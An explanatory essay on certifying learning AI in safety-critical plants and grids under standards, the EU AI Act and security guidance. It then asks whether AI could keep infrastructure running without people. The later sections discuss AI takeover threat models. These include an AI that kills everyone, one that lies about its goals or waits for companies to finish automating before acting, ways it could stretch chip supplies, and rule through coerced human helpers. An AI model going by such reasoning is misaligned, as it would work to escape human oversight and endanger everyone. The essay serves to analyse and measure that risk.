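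Accounts differ on how the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 treats AI. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) describes AI as previously forbidden in industries under the standard, while Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* describes it as not recommended above SIL 1. The second description is more accurate, because engineers may use a technique that is "not recommended" if they justify it and the assessor agrees. The standard's entry is also titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", which suggests that it covers something narrower than every use of a neural network.

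TR 5469 offers a more detailed scheme. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I, which engineers can develop and check with existing safety standards, such as a simple formula whose numbers they understand
- Class II, which needs additional methods, but for which such methods exist
- Class III, for which nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods

It also sorts AI by use. At levels A and B, AI is part of a safety function or helps engineers develop one. At level C, it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D, engineers have isolated it so that it cannot. The scheme allows AI to keep learning after it goes into service only at level D.

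This also rules out some AI outside the safety system, because level C includes, for example, AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Suppose a plant's main controller lets the pressure reach the trip point once in ten years, and the trip fails once in 1,000 times. An explosion would then be expected about once in 10,000 years. If further learning makes the controller worse and the pressure reaches the trip point every year, the figure becomes once in 1,000 years, although the trip is as reliable as before. Most controllers that could cause a trip would therefore belong at level C. The scheme is only an example in a guidance document, but it shows why a separate trip system is not enough to justify approving a controller that keeps learning.

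Binding requirements are being drafted. The draft scope of the next edition of IEC 61508, which the British standards body BSI published for comment, includes class I software, and class II software if it also meets a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not mention class III. The final draft of the software part of IEC 61508 was ready for a vote in June 2026, but ISO/IEC still listed a part of TS 22440 as a committee draft in April. A formal route to approval would not solve the technical problem. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls it an open question how engineers can verify machine-learning components in safety-critical systems at all.

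### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were postponed and now apply from 2 December 2027. The list of high-risk uses does not include chemical plants, though another part of the Act may cover AI in some of their equipment.

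It is less clear whether a program that runs a whole grid would count as a safety component. The Act's definition covers components whose failure endangers people or property. But an explanatory paragraph describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitors.

Article 14 is one of the three articles of the EU AI Act that matter most for a system that learns. It requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, override it, and stop it in a safe state. In a power grid, stopping the AI is safe only if something else can take over at once. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

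Article 15 requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's outputs distort the data it later learns from. The pressure controller could easily create one. Whenever it cuts the feed early, it cannot record what would have happened if it had waited, so no one can tell from its records how many of the cuts were needless.

Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system complies with the Act, after a substantial modification. But if a system continues to learn, changes that its provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This is a sensible way to handle drift, such as by allowing regular corrections as a valve wears. It helps much less with an unforeseen event, which may require a change that nobody documented. For the infrastructure systems on the list, the provider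 also carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body, so a great deal depends on how honestly it sets the range of planned changes.

### Advice from the security agencies

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from seven countries issued voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

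CISA warns that models can drift, for instance when a production process changes. It recommends that operators monitor for drift, keep updating models with new plant data, and validate them in simulation before use. It also recommends deciding in advance how poor the AI's performance may get before the plant returns to ordinary automation. Under this approach, the system learns in tested steps rather than updating itself in the control room, which would skip the validation.

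The agencies write, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety." They advise operators to limit the AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

Alhazmi's later experiment with reasoning models is a reason to keep testing that advice, but not yet to abandon it. Even a perfect record over his 13 scenarios would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 21 percent, while SIL 1 allows no more than 10 percent.

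### Three ways to permit some learning

The simplest solution is to freeze the model and update it in batches. Developers collect new data, train a copy, test it fully and then replace the old version. The weights therefore cannot change during an emergency, but a reasoning model could still adapt by using the readings and messages in its input, which may be the most useful kind of adaptation in the first few hours.

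However, a model that keeps notes can change its behaviour even if its weights stay the same. Sonnet 4.6 won less at poker with a notepad than with no memory, so tests with an empty notepad are weak evidence of how the same model will behave after a year of taking notes at a plant. If the notes can affect safety, engineers should treat each new note as an update, test it with the model, and keep unapproved notes out of important decisions.

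Engineers can also approve a range of changes in advance, as Article 43 allows. The Space Launch System's adaptive controller is a good model. An early version had fixed bounds on its adjustments, so engineers could simulate flights across the whole range. Such a controller can adapt within seconds during an emergency, but only in the ways its designers chose.

The approach becomes impractical as the number of adjustable settings grows. With 20 settings, testing every combination of their highest and lowest values would require 1,048,576 tests, and a neural network has far more than 20 weights. Engineers can approve a large network this way only if they restrict the learning to a few quantities whose effects they understand.

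The most permissive approach is to certify only the limits around the learner, as in the Simplex architecture. The learner can then change freely, even during an emergency, as long as its actions stay inside the limits. But the limits do not adapt to circumstances. At Torrance, for example, the steam flow before the explosion was well above the written minimum, so a certified limit set at that minimum would have allowed that flow.

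TR 5469 notes that simple limits can restrict a learned controller so much that it only imitates the limiter, which removes the reason for having it. A limit may also block the one action that would help. The three approaches work best together, with a frozen model for most decisions, a small approved range for correcting drift, and certified limits around both. This combination would handle wear and changes in feedstock well, but it leaves the system little room to invent a new response to an unforeseen event.

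### How tight should the limits be?

Sharma and Pursiainen, of UiT The Arctic University of Norway, argue that this is right. They write mainly about embodied AI, which acts in the physical world through robots and vehicles. They base their case for bounded autonomy on the claim that AI handles uncertainty it can represent statistically, whereas crises go beyond what designers modelled. A system without a suitable rule may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. Its mistake can then spread, because infrastructures depend on one another.

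They do not conclude that people should approve everything. Stress and overload impair human judgement too, so they match the human role to the task:

- For responses within milliseconds, such as balancing loads on a grid, the AI acts alone within fixed safety constraints.
- For steady operation, a person supervises and can take over.
- For restoring service or other decisions with serious consequences, a person must approve each action first.
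- In a crisis, people set the goals and limits, and the AI works within them.

This is a reasonable division of labour, but Sharma and Pursiainen support it with earlier literature rather than a test. The plant would also have to detect which kind of situation it was in, and one kind can quickly become another. The Iberian cascade, for example, was over before anyone could have set new goals. American nuclear rules offer a model for how people could extend the limits in slower emergencies. Operators may depart from a plant's licence conditions if protecting the public urgently requires it and a licensed senior operator approves. An AI system could likewise propose an action outside its approved range and leave the decision to someone with that authority.

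The case against strict limits is that existing arrangements also fail, and that keeping a better system out of service means losing its benefits. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, describes "huge potential" for AI to improve plant safety, for instance by alerting operators when safety systems may be under stress. Such uses don't require giving the AI control of anything. Railway standards are moving in a similar direction. A planned amendment to the software standard will acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, according to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*.

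Whether an update should be delayed for testing depends on how often updates go wrong. A leak detector might run at 100 plants that each have ten leaks a year. If the current version misses 2 percent of leaks and a new one misses 1 percent, six months of testing means five more missed leaks. But if one update in ten is faulty and misses 20 percent, it would miss 90 more leaks than the current version if nobody noticed for six months. Installing every update immediately would then prevent an average of 4.5 missed leaks per update but cause 9, so the testing is worth the wait. If developers could do the same tests in one month, the delay would add less than one missed leak on average.

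## Could AI keep infrastructure running with no people at all?

Even under the most permissive approach to approval, people still inspect a plant's valves, test its updates and lay its cable. Some writers on AI risk ask what would happen without these workers. An AI that killed everyone would have to run the power plants, mines and chip factories it depends on, and deal with every unforeseen event in them.

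### Self-sufficient AI

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AI systems self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The population includes the chips the AI systems run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that maintain everything. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten.

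The AI systems would first have to repair and replace equipment as it wore out. To grow, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build more data centres and power stations. Later they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves from solar storms. But Cotra notes that if people still did all the maintenance at power stations, even a very capable AI might struggle to build and deploy enough robots to save the grid.

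In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also defines three milestones for the automation of an industry. An industry reaches adequacy when machines can produce anything without people, however slowly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people, and supremacy when removing the people would speed progress up. For the industries that make and run AI, she places supremacy well past the point where they could only just sustain themselves without people. No major industry has reached even adequacy. If nobody could do farm work, for example, tractors would stand still and there would be no harvest.

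An AI population could pass the adequacy test and still shrink. Suppose factories make enough chips each year to replace 40 percent of those in use, chips last six years, and production falls by three quarters without people. In the first year, new chips would replace 10 percent of the original stock, while about 17 percent wore out. The stock would eventually level off at 60 percent of its original size, but only if robots also maintained the factories and power plants.

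### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

AI Impacts, a research group, argues on its blog that an AI that killed all humans would probably destroy itself too. Data centres need electricity from a grid that people run and repair. The processors last about five to seven years, and replacing them requires one of the most complicated supply chains ever built, with only a few companies at each step. Much of the necessary knowledge is local and held in engineers' heads. They pass it on through apprenticeship, and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

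The post considers several objections. A very intelligent AI might work out how to do everything itself, but it could not be sure without testing its skills, and it would be risking its future on them. It could test them first, but people would notice an AI making chips or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. It could also persuade or force skilled people to help, but it would need a great many of them, all over the world.

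A reader replied that the post leaves out obvious partial solutions because it doesn't analyse the problem from the AI's point of view. An AI would not have to make new chips immediately. If chips last six years in use and do not deteriorate in storage, running a tenth of the existing stock at a time could make the supply last about 60 years. Solar panels and batteries could power a small data centre without the grid. The post's argument is strong against an AI that needs today's whole economy, but weaker against one that could survive on a small scale while it rebuilt.

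The point about testing is also incomplete, because companies may openly do the tests themselves to automate their factories. An AI with hostile goals would then only have to wait for them to finish.

### Ten years or fifty

Cotra and Lee debated the subject in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, published in the magazine Asterisk. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median forecast is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

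Lee's forecast rests largely on how slowly robots have spread. Six years before the interview, he wrote that Starship's sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to appear everywhere. They were simple boxes on wheels that already worked well. Starship has since grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere, perhaps because they need human maintenance and earn little profit. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a good humanoid prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable robots. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly thinks that making a technology work at scale is orders of magnitude harder than satisfying the first few dozen customers.

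Cotra expects companies to automate software and physical work in parallel while AI becomes much more intelligent overall. She also includes a path without robots, in which a superintelligent AI invents tiny self-replicating machines. Lee doubts that this would happen quickly. They therefore disagree partly about how fast a superintelligence could invent new technology, and evidence from factories cannot settle that question.

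### If the chip industry's staff vanished

Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular problem. The remaining people could still do the physical work, so the delay would come from missing knowledge rather than a lack of robots.

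Something like this has happened on a small scale. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, and later needed more of it. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, many experienced staff had retired, and government auditors found that the responsible agency had kept few records of the process. The agency eventually made new Fogbank that was at least as good as the old. It had struggled partly because its new process removed an impurity that the material needed. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so even interviewing them all might not have helped.

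MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued that if nuclear weapons designers stopped work and trained no successors, building the weapons again would be partly reinvention rather than copying. Fogbank fits this description and gives some support to both sides of the debate. Lost knowledge caused serious trouble in producing a single material, but scientists recovered it by experiment. They also had a working economy to supply them, which an AI without people would not have.

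Cotra replies to the thought experiment that developers will already have trained AI on the Taiwanese workers' tasks, because automating them is profitable. Cotra adds that AI may learn well enough to pick up a new job by reading the textbooks, doing the work badly at first, and improving by trial and error.

### Does profit reach every task?

The first reply is convincing for common tasks at chip factories. Demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the main manufacturer, and a factory that needed fewer specialists would be easier to build in other countries. But Lee suspects that most routine tasks in these factories are already automated and that people remain largely to fix machines. Unusual repairs provide the fewest examples for AI to learn from. Pooling records from many factories would help, if competing chipmakers agreed to it.

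The interviewer, Clara Collier, asked about the thousands of components further up the supply chain, where the incentive is weaker. Chip production can involve more than 1,000 process steps and up to 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD figures cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 99.9 percent chance of running without people, the chance of all of them doing so would be about 37 percent.

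Cotra's answer is general-purpose robotics. Suppose ten people in the world do a certain job, and each costs $50,000 a year. A special machine that costs $20 million to develop would take 40 years to pay for itself. If a general-purpose robot could take over the job for $50,000, it would pay for itself in about five weeks. The chances for each step would also no longer be independent, because a robot that could learn 999 of the jobs could probably learn the last one. Much therefore depends on how cheaply an AI can learn one more task.

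Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a job and hire a person for the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Some factories have gone further. Since 2001, the Japanese manufacturer FANUC has run an unlit factory where robots assemble other robots without human supervision, according to *Beyond chatbots* (2025), from the Swiss business school IMD. But FANUC still relies on suppliers and power stations that employ people.

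In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder argues that a few tasks of this kind would hardly slow the economy. Binder assumes that AI can already do all the cognitive work that people do. If people still have to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 can move to it, so production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't show that AI could manage without people, because production could stop altogether if no one were left to do the remaining task. However, as production approached the 20-fold limit, workers for that task would become scarce and expensive, which would give companies a strong reason to automate it too.

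### When trial and error destroys the equipment

Cotra's second reply, that AI could learn new jobs by trial and error, depends on how much damage the errors do. Suppose an AI needs 200 attempts to learn to adjust a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns on chips, and one attempt in 50 ruins the machine. The AI would ruin four machines on average. An industry with spare machines and a working supplier could replace them. Without people, the AI would have to build the replacements itself, in factories it might still be learning to run.

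Learning would also take time, because a wafer spends roughly three months in an advanced chip factory. If a mistake shows up only in the finished chip, the AI gets about four rounds of correction a year. It could try many settings in parallel, but each trial would use up wafers and machine time.

In an earlier exchange with readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI, Lee argued that simulation cannot remove the need for physical tests. A simulation has to simplify, and only a test can show whether the simplifications were right. A supplier's part may also differ from its specifications. One reader answered that engineers use past data and models to build new skyscrapers correctly the first time. But a chip process has very little room for error compared with a skyscraper, which is built with generous safety margins.

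In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss a related limit that Narayanan proposed. Systems have to encounter failures in the real world before they can learn from them, and people may be reluctant to be the test subjects. An AI with no people to protect would not face that reluctance. For example, it could tolerate a toxic leak that no regulator would allow, as long as its equipment survived.

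Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, describes ENPIRE, NVIDIA software that has robots try something, see the result and try again. Clark calls it a crude form of self-improvement. It is early evidence that machines can practise physical skills without a person directing each attempt. Practising on an expensive machine or a live power grid would require much better risk control, and a grid cannot stop between attempts.

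### Are the robots or the knowledge missing?

AI Impacts points out that a robot with perfect hands would still have to learn each trade, as people do. Cotra thinks software is the main reason robots are not very useful today, while Lee sees two serious hardware problems: robots lack the fine sense of touch of human hands, and they need frequent repair, whereas human bodies work for decades.

Binder agrees with Cotra. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for more than half a century, and people have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with a simple two-fingered hook. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock, replacing $30-an-hour labour, would pay for itself in six weeks.

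Frequent breakdowns could overturn that calculation. At $30 an hour, the robot does $5,040 worth of work a week. If it broke down every week, as in one of Lee's examples, and each repair cost $5,000, it would take more than 14 years to pay for itself. Remote manipulators show that machines can do skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply for years without human mechanics.

Researchers could test a robot's hardware and an AI's knowledge separately on the same repair. In one trial, an expert would control the robot remotely to do the repair, and failure would suggest that the hardware was inadequate. In the other, an AI would guide an untrained person through the repair, and failure would suggest that the AI lacked the knowledge or could not explain it.

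### AI with human hands

Cotra raises the possibility that an AI could direct unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces instead of relying on specialists. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but doubts people would put up with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly expects that AI could manage the people who build the first advanced robots.

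Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people AI would still need to keep infrastructure running. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would need only thousands of human helpers. Lee suggests tens of millions of people, though he is unsure of the number. He expects to need so many because the remaining tasks are scattered. If a robot at a mine in Chile gets stuck, someone has to be at that mine. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes about five people, so 5,000 sites would need 25,000 people even if each site needed only one helper at a time. An AI economy with fewer products and fewer sites could need fewer people.

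AI instructions through an earpiece would work best for jobs where a camera can capture the important cues. The fire commander recognised an unsafe roof by walking on it, and a camera on a beginner's head would have missed that cue. Each job done this way would also give the AI a recording to learn from, so the need for human workers would gradually fall.

### What dependence on people protects against

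According to the AI Impacts argument, an AI with long-term goals has a reason not to kill everyone before it can replace them. That reason wouldn't stop an AI that doesn't care about its own survival, an AI that overestimates its abilities, or a person who uses AI to build a weapon. AI Impacts accepts that an AI might destroy itself along with humanity.

An AI could also take control while people were still alive. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly rule the world securely while still depending on people for important physical work. Needing workers would give the AI systems a reason to keep people alive, but not a reason to leave them free. Lee thinks organisations would become suspicious if a stranger began asking many employees oddly specific questions, but one of his readers pointed out that large companies often fall for fake emails.

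Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has given citizens some influence over their rulers. Binder warns that automation could remove much of that influence, even without hostile AI, long before AI could run infrastructure without technicians.

AI's dependence on people may still delay an AI takeover, and Cotra wants researchers to measure how much of that dependence remains. They would map every step of AI production, record which tasks people still do, and track how many people the AI systems could not do without. She guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. If it fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough for an AI to take over. The map should also include how long it takes to train a replacement for each job, because losing a few hundred specialists could stop production sooner than losing a million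 labourers whom an AI could replace with anyone willing to take instructions through an earpiece.
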